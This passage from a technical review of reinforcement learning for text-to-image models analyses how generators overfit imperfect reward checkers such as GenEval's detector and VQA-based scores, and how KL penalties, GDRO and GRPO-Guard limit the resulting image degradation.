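| A cow and a horse | 9 of 32 | 30 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

Without the penalty, the model switched from drawing a toy bear to drawing the animal. For "a brown orange", it switched from an ordinary orange fruit to a dried slice. Neither prompt was in the training set, so the changes came from training on other prompts. The dried slice is arguably an improvement, since it is brown. The new bear is harder to call an improvement, because someone who asks for a purple bear might want either kind. The score on the bear prompt rose from zero to perfect because the model now drew the animal, which is what the detector labels as a bear.

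The same training gave every picture a pale background and produced nearly identical compositions from different starting noise, but the reward measured neither effect. Results for some prompts, such as the white sandwich, also got worse by the detector's standard. The overall GenEval score would not have shown these problems or how much the two trained models differed on individual prompts. Their success rates differed by more than ten percentage points on 117 of the 553 prompts, but 62 of those differences favoured the model without the penalty and 55 favoured the other, so their average scores were less than one point apart.

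Some disagreements about words remained. All three models drew the kite in "a black kite and a green bear" as a bird. The black kite is a species of bird of prey, but the detector looks for the toy, so it never accepted the bird.

### A detector that fell behind

The detector's results have differed more often from people's judgments as generators have improved. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath and colleagues had three people judge each image that eight generators produced from the original GenEval prompts. Including images from rewritten prompts, they collected 23,226 judgments.

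| Generator | Detector's score | Human score | Human minus detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

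People ranked Gemini's images first, while the detector ranked them third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. The detector rejected 24.6% of Gemini's images and people rejected only 6.9%, so at least 72% of the images the detector rejected must have been correct. The GPT-5.5 audit in *EPIC* also found many correct images among the rejections for a different generator. Even among those rejected for colour, it judged 29 of 41 correct.

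The checker makes mistakes partly because its detector was trained on ordinary photographs and partly because its rules are fixed. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table. In a natural picture, the table's bounding box covers most of the suitcase's, and GenEval's position rule is likely to fail the image because the boxes overlap too much.

A reward with this rule trains the generator to separate objects. For "a book above a laptop", the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium usually drew a book lying on a laptop. The detector accepted 1 of 128 such images, often because the book hid the laptop. After Flow-GRPO training, the model drew the two objects separately on a plain background, and the detector accepted 31 of 32. Many people would have accepted a book lying on a laptop. Zhang and Liu count this prompt among the 31 position prompts on which the original model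 failed 32 times in a row, so some of the gain on positions may come from learning the detector's rule for "above". That can't explain most of the gain, because other failures, such as drawing a dog wearing a tie instead of to the right of it, are wrong by any standard, and because human labels in Bhatnagar's study also showed a large gain on positions.

### The replacement score

The new benchmark replaces the detector with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a score called Soft-TIFA. Soft-TIFA uses templates to turn each object, attribute, count and relation in the prompt into a question, then averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the expected answers. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements that are correct, and the geometric mean estimates whether the whole image is correct.

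Kamath and colleagues tested how often each score ranks a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The geometric mean did so 94.5% of the time and the arithmetic mean 93.0%. VQAScore, which uses a single question, did so 92.4% of the time with the same checker and 91.2% with GPT-4o. These figures probably overstate how well all the scores would work as rewards. The pairs mix prompts of different difficulty, and a score can rank many of them correctly just by being higher on short prompts, which generators usually get right. That doesn't help in GRPO, where the score must rank pictures made from the same prompt.

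Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't by itself keep the checker accurate on newer generators. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three versions of Qwen's model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each version agreed well with human judgments on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement declined less, possibly because a question about one element depends less on the rest of the picture. The researchers warn that it may also drift over time.

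### Questions whose right answer is always "yes"

The correct answer to every question in CompGen's reward is "yes", so a checker that always answered "yes" would give a blank image the maximum score. For the example of a white rabbit eating a carrot under an apple tree, the supplement to *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* lists nine questions, including "Is the rabbit white?" and "Is the rabbit under the tree?"

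A uniform bias toward answering "yes" would do limited harm under GRPO, because anything added equally to every image's score in a group cancels out. The bias can still weaken the reward by narrowing the gap between the scores for correct and wrong elements. If a checker gives correct elements 0.98 on average and wrong ones 0.60, fixing an element raises its score by an average of 0.38, which other variation in the group can easily obscure.

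The main danger is a checker whose bias toward "yes" depends on the picture. Suppose a checker tends to output "yes" when asked whether the dog is to the right of the cat if the two animals are close together. Training would then move the animals closer together without putting the dog on the correct side. No one has shown this happening with CompGen's reward. Rewards for wrong pictures might explain the poor results with InstructBLIP, its weakest checker, but a checker that answered at random could have much the same effect.

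The GenEval 2 results allow a rough estimate of how lenient a more recent checker is. People judged 33.7% of the elements in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images correct, and Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean was 40.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the figures were 84.4% and 82.8%. So the checker overrated the generator that made many mistakes and slightly underrated the one that made few. If h is the share of elements that people judged correct, the formula

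score ≈ 0.96 · h + 0.13 · (1 − h)

matches the averages for all eight generators to within two points. On this estimate, Qwen3-VL-8B gives a correct element 0.96 on average and a wrong one 0.13. The calculation assumes that the checker is equally accurate on every generator's images, and the people involved judged only half of the benchmark.

An average of 0.13 could mean that the checker gives every wrong element 0.13, which would cancel out within a group, or that it fully accepts about one wrong element in eight. In the second case, if a group of 24 pictures all had the dog on the wrong side, three would pass. If nothing else varied, those three would each get an advantage of 2.65 for a relation they don't show.

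A checker's leniency varies with what it is checking. *IGenBench* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on generated infographics with human verdicts. Gemini and people disagreed on 2.5% of questions about titles and on none about the order of items. They disagreed on 12.1% of questions about how the graphic encoded its data, mostly because Gemini missed subtle errors and accepted the graphic. In contrast, Kamath and colleagues found that their vision-language models were stricter than people about actions such as "chasing".

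For left and right, the best evidence is still the test by Li and colleagues, in which Qwen3.6-27B gave the wrong caption the higher probability about 25% of the time. CompGen's reward also uses probabilities. One of the two captions was always true, so the test measured accuracy on photographs rather than a tendency to agree. That error rate would still give training many errors to exploit if they follow a pattern.

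Question-based scores may also be worse at ranking pictures than their agreement with people suggests. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested whether such scores correctly rank pictures of the same prompt that contain more and more errors. On natural errors made by image generators, TIFA and the score based on the Davidsonian Scene Graph were not significantly better than CLIPScore. The checkers of that time were weaker than Qwen3-VL, so the result may no longer hold. But the test is closer to how GRPO uses a reward than a comparison across different prompts is, because GRPO also compares pictures of the same prompt.

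## Images that satisfy the reward and get worse in other ways

Even with a perfect checker, training can make a generator worse at things the reward doesn't measure, such as anatomy, texture and background. Several groups have found this kind of damage, though they disagree about how severe it is.

### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small autoregressive generator, separately with each of these rewards:

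- HPS, a preference score.
- Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps on the same set of prompts, and the team tracked eight automatic scores throughout. Training on each reward raised that reward's own score. Training on the detector or ORM lowered HPS, an aesthetic score and DeQA, which measures blur, damaged texture and similar distortions. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's and ORM's scores, and soon after 1,200 steps the scores began to collapse. The combined reward gave steadier but more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, none of which served as a reward, didn't rise consistently in any run.

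Training with HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training with the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All four rewards left the model drawing bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged into each other, including a human body with a bear's head. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports similar trends in the scores of the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

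### Flaws that leave the score unchanged

To test whether the rewards penalize such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair generated from the same prompt. People had judged one picture in each pair free of structural flaws and the other flawed. The table shows which picture ranked higher under each score.

| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
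|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |

The detector and ORM gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs. With the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", for example, the detector gave both pictures 1.0 and ORM gave both 0. These two scores measure little beyond whether objects are recognizable, and a deformed chair is still recognizable as a chair. HPS never gave both pictures the same score, but it favoured the clean one only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

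A bent racket mostly earns the same reward as a straight one, so training reinforces both alike. When the detector scored the two pictures in a pair differently, it gave the clean one the higher reward 46 times out of 59. The pairs therefore support a weaker claim than the one Hong and colleagues make, which is that the flaws are a loophole the model exploits to raise its reward.

The pairs also test the rewards rather than the effect of training. Nobody counted flaws in the model's pictures before and after training, and results on two outside benchmarks are mixed. In WISE, GPT-4o rates how realistic the pictures are. In EvalAlign, a fine-tuned vision-language model rates their faithfulness, meaning how well their content fits reality.

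| Reward | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Faithfulness, 1B model | Faithfulness, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.896 |

The small model's realism rose under every reward. The large model's fell under HPS and the detector but rose under the other two, and faithfulness hardly changed. The small model may start out so weak that making objects more recognizable also makes them more realistic, while the large model has more room to get worse. The study shows that these rewards mostly ignore structural flaws and that models trained on them still produce such flaws, but not that training made the flaws more common. None of the rewards meaningfully improved results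 on another scorer, which the team built to penalize artifacts.

### Flat drawings on plain backgrounds

Flow-matching models also produce these simple scenes, in a more extreme form. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, reran Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev as a baseline for their own method. When the GenEval score had risen from 0.62 to 0.85, most pictures looked like flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion to each other. The supplement shows this for prompts such as "a photo of a purple suitcase and an orange pizza", next to detailed pictures from the original model. At 0.89 the loss of detail was worse. The detector can give full marks to these flat pictures as well as to much richer ones.

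The same team also trained the model to render requested text, with a reward based on software that reads the lettering in the picture. Slanted lettering that people could read correctly scored only 0.50. Flow-GRPO learned to write large, straight letters, which scored 1.0, and in one case it replaced a map entirely with a giant banner. That picture shows both kinds of failure, because the checker's error on slanted text pushed the model towards large letters, and losing the map didn't lower a score that measured only the text.

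People noticed a loss of quality in Flow-GRPO's pictures. Twenty-one participants looked at 20 sets of four pictures from the text task and chose the best in each set for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality. They mostly called text accuracy a tie among the trained models. On general quality, the original FLUX.1-dev won 33.1% of the votes, compared with 17.9% for Flow-GRPO at a reward of 0.87 and 8.1% at 0.95. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not run this test on the GenEval pictures.

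*GARDO* (2025) also found that Flow-GRPO raised the text-reading reward but lowered image quality. This loss is avoidable, though. The method in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) matched Flow-GRPO's text accuracy of 0.91 and won 85.3% of comparisons with it on aesthetics.

### A score corrected for hacking

Wang, Chen and colleagues wanted a single number that would fall when a model's reward rose at the expense of its pictures. They used UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates a picture's match with the prompt, its coherence and its style from 1 to 5, and defined

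corrected score = r · (û − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the GenEval score and û is the average of the coherence and style ratings. The average excludes the rating for match with the prompt because that rating kept rising as the pictures got flatter. A flat drawing with the right objects matches GenEval's short prompts well.

| Model | GenEval | Match | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
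| FLUX.1-dev | 0.618 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 | 0.465 |
| Flow-GRPO, 680 steps | 0.852 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 | 0.476 |
| Flow-GRPO, 920 steps | 0.893 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 0.464 |
| GDRO, 700 steps | 0.852 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.16 | 0.515 |

By this measure, Flow-GRPO produced its best model after about 100 GPU-hours. Over the next 240 GPU-hours, losses in other qualities outweighed the further gains in reward. After 920 steps, the corrected score had returned to its starting value.

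That conclusion depends heavily on the number 3 in the formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues chose it because û mostly falls between 3 and 4. Subtracting 3 turns a drop in û from 3.43 to 3.30 into a loss of 31%, which cancels a 45% gain in GenEval. If they had subtracted 1, the bottom of the rating scale, the corrected score would have risen throughout, from 1.70 to 2.18 to 2.25. Flow-GRPO's last model would then have scored slightly higher than GDRO's (2.25 against 2.22). The paper acknowledges that the score can't measure the degree of hacking precisely. The ratings themselves are more informative. Coherence and style fell by only 3% and 5% while the pictures turned into flat drawings, so a small drop in an automatic rating can accompany a large visible change.

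GDRO also did better than Flow-GRPO at the same GenEval score without any help from the formula, with higher coherence and style. The method generates 16 pictures per prompt from the original model in advance, scores them once, and trains on groups of six from this fixed collection. For each picture it adds noise and computes

s = −β · ( ‖v_true − v‖² − ‖v_true − v_original‖² )

where v_true is the correct direction, v the trained network's prediction and v_original the original network's. A picture has a positive s if the trained network has become better at denoising it, which means the picture has become more likely. The loss makes the ranking by s follow the ranking by reward. It converts the group's rewards into target probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), with τ = 0.05, and does the same with s, using exp(s). It compares the two sets of probabilities, drops the best picture, and repeats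 with those that remain. With two pictures at 1.0 and 0.75, the better one gets a target of 99.3%. An extra term keeps the network good at denoising the best picture, since otherwise the loss can be satisfied by making every picture less likely and the bad ones most of all.

GDRO's pictures probably stay richer than Flow-GRPO's because all of its training pictures come from the original model. Flow-GRPO trains on its own latest output, so once its scenes become plainer, they can become plainer still in the next round. Wang, Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation. GDRO's coherence and style also fell below the original model's.

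### The dispute over Flow-GRPO

In the original Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues wrote that "very little reward hacking occurred" when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to GenEval, and compared training with and without the KL penalty.

| Score | Original model | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
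| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

Flow-GRPO's claim is about the model trained with the penalty, and the scores support it. Without the penalty, quality fell sharply at the same GenEval score. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which shares five of Flow-GRPO's nine authors, also found a drop in quality when it trained the same model without a penalty to a GenEval score of 0.94. UnifiedReward fell from 3.31 to 3.05 and ImageReward from 1.06 to 0.85, which the paper calls severe reward hacking.

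The KL penalty is therefore the best candidate explanation for why *GDRO* found so much more damage. Wang, Chen and colleagues don't say whether their Flow-GRPO baseline had a penalty, or how strong it was. The flat drawings they report resemble the pale backgrounds that Zhang and Liu saw in the published Flow-GRPO model trained without a penalty. But the base models differ too, and a penalty weight that prevents damage in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium might be too weak for FLUX.1-dev. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) omits the penalty from most experiments because the penalty slows training, but keeps it for GenEval, where removing it lowered performance.

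Training length can't be the main reason. Flow-GRPO took longer to reach 0.95 with the penalty than without it, yet its images still did better on these scores. In *GDRO*, the damage was obvious after 680 steps. Longer training does make images worse within a given run, as coherence and style both fell between steps 680 and 920.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measurements. *GDRO* rated images made from GenEval-style prompts, where habits learned in training should be strongest. A model could draw flat scenes for "a photo of a vase and a horse" and still draw rich ones for DrawBench prompts that describe a setting. The damage evidently spreads to other prompts without the penalty, but even with it, some might remain on the short prompts, where DrawBench would not measure it. Liu and colleagues themselves mention occasional hacking on certain prompts.

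Their four image-quality measures are also poor at detecting some kinds of damage. In the table of 202 pairs, the aesthetic score favoured the flawed picture more often than not, DeQA did no better than chance, UnifiedReward tied on nearly half the pairs, and even ImageReward favoured the flawed picture in 62. ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward also partly measure how well a picture matches its prompt, so better composition can hide a loss of quality. In the model trained with the penalty, those three scores rose while the aesthetic score and DeQA fell slightly. These results are good evidence that the penalty prevents gross degradation, but much weaker evidence about merged limbs or missing backgrounds.

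Human evaluations cover only parts of this dispute. In *GRPO-Guard*, evaluators compared 100 pairs of pictures per task, and for GenEval they clearly favoured the paper's modified training over plain Flow-GRPO on image quality. That comparison leaves out both the original model and the model trained with the penalty. Settling the dispute would require showing people pictures from all three, made from GenEval prompts.

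### Why the background disappears

The simplest explanation is that the reward leaves the background out, so nothing protects it. That isn't quite enough. Suppose training raises each picture's probability in proportion to exp(η · reward), where η grows as training goes on. The average of any property u, such as the amount of background detail, then changes at the rate

d(average u) / dη = covariance of u and the reward

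If the reward is unrelated to the background, the covariance is zero, and the background drifts at random toward plainer or busier as the network changes for other reasons. Real training only approximates this formula, because changing the network for one picture changes it for others. But random drift is a poor explanation for scenes becoming simpler in all three of Janus-Pro, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so plainer pictures must tend to get higher rewards.

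Scene-graph rewards could favor plain scenes, because a detector is likely to find an object more reliably when nothing overlaps it or looks like it. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of correct pictures with a plain background and 80% of those with a busy one. If half the pictures are plain at first and the model learns to imitate only the accepted ones, 54% are plain after one round and 85% after ten. The counting rule in Flow-GRPO's reward adds a more direct incentive for empty scenes. For "a photo of a person and a snowboard", one bystander on the slope makes two people instead of one and cuts the reward from 1 to 0.5, a risk that an empty slope avoids.

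The evidence for this account is mostly indirect. The clearest case is the text task. *GDRO* shows that the reading software gives half marks to correct but slanted lettering, and that the model then makes its letters straighter and larger. For objects, Hong and colleagues attribute the simple scenes to rewards that depend on how easily a checker recognizes the objects, but they don't measure this effect. None of these studies compared the detector's scores for the same correctly drawn objects on plain and busy backgrounds, which would be an easy test.

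Two comparisons suggest that the content of the reward matters. In the Janus-Pro experiments, which used the same model and prompts for both rewards, HPS led to vivid backgrounds and the detector led to simple scenes. In Liu and colleagues' runs without the penalty, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 under the GenEval reward and to 3.66 under the text reward, but rose to 4.16 under PickScore, which rates the whole picture. These runs are weaker evidence because their prompts also differed. However, Wang, Liang and colleagues found that PickScore led to distorted bodies and nearly identical faces.

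*GRPO-Guard* puts most of the blame on the training method instead. When an update moves the mean of a denoising step by Δμ, the average logarithm of the ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities is

average of log ρ = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σₜ²Δt)

where Δt is the step length. This is always negative, so ρ is usually below 1 and rarely reaches the upper limit at which clipping would stop the update. In Wang, Liang and colleagues' measurements, it never did. Clipping therefore restrained the push away from bad pictures but not the pull towards good ones. They also looked at the trained model's guesses of the final picture early in denoising. These already contained little more than the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, with no surroundings. In the last steps the model failed to refine fine details and left noise in the picture.

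Faulty clipping could explain why training does so much damage, but not why the damage takes the form of empty backgrounds. Wang, Liang and colleagues corrected the ratios and evened out the updates across steps. This raised a combined quality score, on which the original model scores 1, from 0.84 to 0.89 at about the same GenEval score. That recovers about a third of the loss, though they also used a lower learning rate. They acknowledge that their method can't remove hacking that comes from the reward itself. White backgrounds also appear with DiffusionNFT, which has no probability ratios to clip. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that DiffusionNFT produced fewer of them with a different KL penalty, at a similarly high reward.

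All of these cases come from detectors, text-reading software, preference scores and vision-language models that judge the picture directly. None of them penalizes scenery itself, but F1 between two scene graphs does, so using it as a reward would probably empty the background faster.

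## Limiting how far training moves the model

Flow-GRPO's pictures kept most of their quality when training included a KL penalty and lost much of it without one. The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but doesn't change the checker or the reward. Several newer methods also restrain the optimizer instead of improving the checker.

### The cost of moving one step

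KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each denoising step, the trained model and the original model both define a Gaussian for the next picture, with different means but the same variance. The divergence is then the squared shift of the mean over twice the variance:

KL = ‖μ − μ_original‖² / (2σₜ²Δt)

Here σₜ²Δt is the variance of the noise that the sampler adds in a step of length Δt. Training averages the penalty over the steps, multiplies it by a weight β, and subtracts the result from the objective. Computing the penalty requires running both the original and trained networks on each noisy image.

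With Flow-GRPO's sampler, changing the network's output by Δv shifts the mean by (1 + a²/2)·Δt·Δv, where a is the noise level. For a = 0.7, the penalty becomes

KL ≈ 1.58 · Δt · ((1 − t) / t) · ‖Δv‖²

The penalty for the same change in the network's output is therefore nine times as large at t = 0.25, when the picture is mostly finished, as at t = 0.75, when it is mostly noise. Early steps fix the layout and late steps fix the details, so the penalty restricts changes to texture more than changes to object positions. This may partly explain why Flow-GRPO could learn positions without losing much image quality.

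In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) extended the penalty to text-to-image diffusion models. They wanted to limit the change in the distribution of final images, but nobody can compute that divergence directly. They proved that it is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so they penalized the sum. The sum can be larger because it also penalizes the model for reaching the same image by a different path.

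They tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", with ImageReward as the reward. Without the penalty, the model produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the images scored high on both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic measure. In a larger run on 183 prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35.

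### What the penalty preserves

If training could reach the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of each image x would be

p(x) = p_original(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, turned the same formula, applied to whole denoising paths, into a training method. For two images a and b of the same prompt, it implies

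log [p(a) / p_original(a)] − log [p(b) / p_original(b)] = (r(a) − r(b)) / β

PRDP computes the left side of the equation from the stored steps and trains the network until this value predicts the reward difference on the right. A model that predicts every difference perfectly is the optimum of the penalized objective.

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the KL weight, β, by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 animals, with an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt as the reward. Models trained with DDPO, which has no KL penalty, or with PRDP at β = 0.1 ended up producing similar images for every animal. With PRDP at β = 10, the model still produced the requested animals, and its aesthetic score rose well above the original model's. The right weight depends on the scale of the reward. In the paper's experiments with preference scores, β was 0.00003 or less.

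The formula also implies that, at the optimum, training leaves the ratio of two images' probabilities unchanged if they have the same reward. Suppose 5% of the original model's correct dog-and-cat pictures contain a five-legged dog, and the checker ignores legs. At the optimum, 5% of the trained model's correct pictures still contain one. The penalty therefore protects qualities that the reward leaves out, unless they affect the score indirectly. For example, if the detector finds objects more easily on plain backgrounds, plain backgrounds become more common even at the optimum.

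The penalty gives no such protection against checker errors. Suppose the original model draws six turtles correctly 0.1% of the time, and the checker wrongly accepts another 1% of its pictures because they contain a written number. The reward is 1 for every accepted picture and 0 for the rest.

| Penalty weight β | Six turtles | Written number | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
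| 0.5 | 0.7% | 6.9% | 92.4% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 90.5% | 0.4% |

There are ten false successes for every real one at every penalty weight, so a stronger penalty reduces false successes only by reducing real ones in the same proportion. The formula contains the checker's score and the original model's probabilities, and neither shows whether the turtles are really there.

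### Is it the same as stopping early?

A much simpler way to limit the model's movement is to stop training sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that a KL penalty on language models acted much like early stopping. At a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not improve the score from a stand-in for the true reward.

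There is a theoretical reason to expect this. In an idealized account, training multiplies each picture's probability by a factor proportional to exp(η · reward), so the model at any moment is the optimum of the penalized objective with β = 1/η. Stopping at the right moment would therefore give exactly the same model as training with the penalty.

Liu and colleagues compared learning curves for image generators with and without the penalty on three tasks and concluded that the penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping. The penalized runs took longer to reach the same reward but produced better images. An unpenalized run may spend many steps near its maximum reward before it ends, so an earlier version of that model might have produced somewhat better images, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap in quality.

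The idealized account probably fails because a real network uses the same weights for every image. Learning to put a dog on the right can also change its fur and the lighting, and without a KL penalty these side effects can accumulate. With the penalty, training tends to reverse any change that increases the KL divergence without increasing the reward.

Results from two other papers also support using the penalty. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained a discrete flow model, which generates images as discrete symbols instead of continuous values, on the GenEval reward. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 significantly improved most of the other scores on DrawBench. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a FLUX.2 model on several rewards at once. A moderate penalty reduced early hacking of the easier rewards, such as PickScore, and raised the final GenEval 2 score without lowering any other final reward. Stopping the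 unpenalized run earlier would probably not have raised its final GenEval 2 score.

### The price of staying close

The penalty also makes it harder to correct the original model's mistakes. After Flow-GRPO training with the penalty, for example, the model still drew the purple bear as a toy.

A mistake is harder to remove when the original model rarely produces the alternative. Suppose the original model draws the animal instead of the toy once in a million attempts, and that this raises the reward from 0 to 1. At the optimum, the model would draw the animal 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and almost always with β = 0.05. But training can't reinforce a picture that never appears in any group, so even a small β may not be enough unless training on other prompts makes the animal more likely.

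Training with a penalty can still change some of the original model's tendencies. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to produce pictures related to the whiskey brand. After Fan and colleagues trained it on that prompt, it produced pictures of the flowers, and the average ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

The penalty's more general drawback is that it slows training. In *GARDO*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.95 after 2,000 steps of training on the GenEval reward without a penalty, but only 0.81 with β = 0.01. Another experiment trained the model to draw one to nine objects and then tested it on ten and eleven.

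| Training | Counts used in training | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |

The stronger penalty limited progress on both the practised counts and the new ones, ten and eleven. The weaker penalty slowed progress on the practised counts by 21 points but made almost no difference to the new ones. It doesn't seem to have kept the model from discovering anything new, at least in this task.

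### GRPO-Guard

Clipping should also keep training from moving the model too far, by ending a step's contribution once its probability ratio ρ has changed enough. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues found that it worked on bad pictures but not on good ones. If z is the random noise that produced a picture at one step, and an update moves the mean of that step by Δμ, then

log ρ = Δμ·z / (σₜ√Δt) − ‖Δμ‖² / (2σₜ²Δt)

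The first term is positive when the mean moves in the direction the noise pushed the picture, as it should when the picture is good. The second term is always negative, and Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute the ratio's drift below 1 to it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because an exact probability ratio averages 1 over pictures drawn with the old weights. The measured drift probably comes from code that averages the log-probability over all the numbers in a picture instead of summing it. Averaging shrinks the random first term much more than the second. Suppose a picture consists of 65,536 numbers and an update shifts each one by 2% of the noise's standard deviation. The averaged log ρ then has a mean of −0.0002 and a standard deviation of about 0.00008. With clipping at 0.0001 on either side, about nine in ten values fall below the lower limit, and almost none reach the upper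 one.

If ρ never reaches the upper limit, training keeps pushing the model towards an image that the checker has overrated every time it reuses that image.

GRPO-Guard removes the second term and rescales the first:

log ρ̂ = σₜ√Δt · ( log ρ + ‖Δμ‖² / (2σₜ²Δt) ) = Δμ·z

GRPO-Guard's new ratio is centred on 1 and has a similar spread at every step, so the same pair of limits works throughout. The method also divides each step's loss by Δt. The size of the gradient varied about twentyfold between steps in plain Flow-GRPO, where it was largest near the end of denoising, and by a factor of about 2.5 with GRPO-Guard.

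To test for over-optimization, Wang, Liang and colleagues compared each training reward with a composite of three scores not used in training: HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divided each score by the original model's and averaged the results, so the original model scores 1. The FLUX.1-dev runs used DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO that keeps the noise level constant. None of the runs had a KL penalty.

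| Model and training reward | Reward, plain | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Composite, plain | Composite, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

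GRPO-Guard raised the composite in every case at about the same reward, and on FLUX.1-dev it removed all of the measured loss. The GRPO-Guard runs also used a lower learning rate than the plain runs, by two thirds on Stable Diffusion and one third on FLUX.1-dev, which may explain some of the benefit.

The composite also misses some failures. In the plain PickScore run, it rose to 1.16 even though the model was drawing distorted bodies and nearly identical faces. Its three components all measure something close to what PickScore measures, so they are a poor check on a model trained with PickScore. They are more useful for checking models trained with the GenEval and text rewards.

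On the text task, correcting the average of the ratio alone slowed the loss of quality considerably. Equalizing its spread as well helped further but made the reward rise a little more slowly. In the same experiments, TempFlow-GRPO's step weights made the reward rise much faster, but the composite score began to fall much sooner.

### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

A KL penalty normally applies to every picture. *GARDO* applies it to only about 10% of them, choosing those whose reward looks least trustworthy. For each picture in a batch, the program finds the share of the other pictures that it beats on the training reward. It then does the same with an aesthetic score and with ImageReward, and computes

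suspicion = share beaten on the reward − average share beaten on the other two scores

If a picture beats 95% of the batch on the GenEval reward, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, its suspicion is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, or 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. A picture that ranks high on all three has a suspicion near zero and usually isn't penalized.

*GARDO* also updates the reference model that the penalty measures distance from. It replaces the reference with the current model whenever the two are too far apart, or after a fixed number of steps. This lets training continue at full speed, but it also removes any limit on how far the model can move from the original. If the model has learned to draw flat backgrounds before a reset, the penalty then discourages it from moving away from them.

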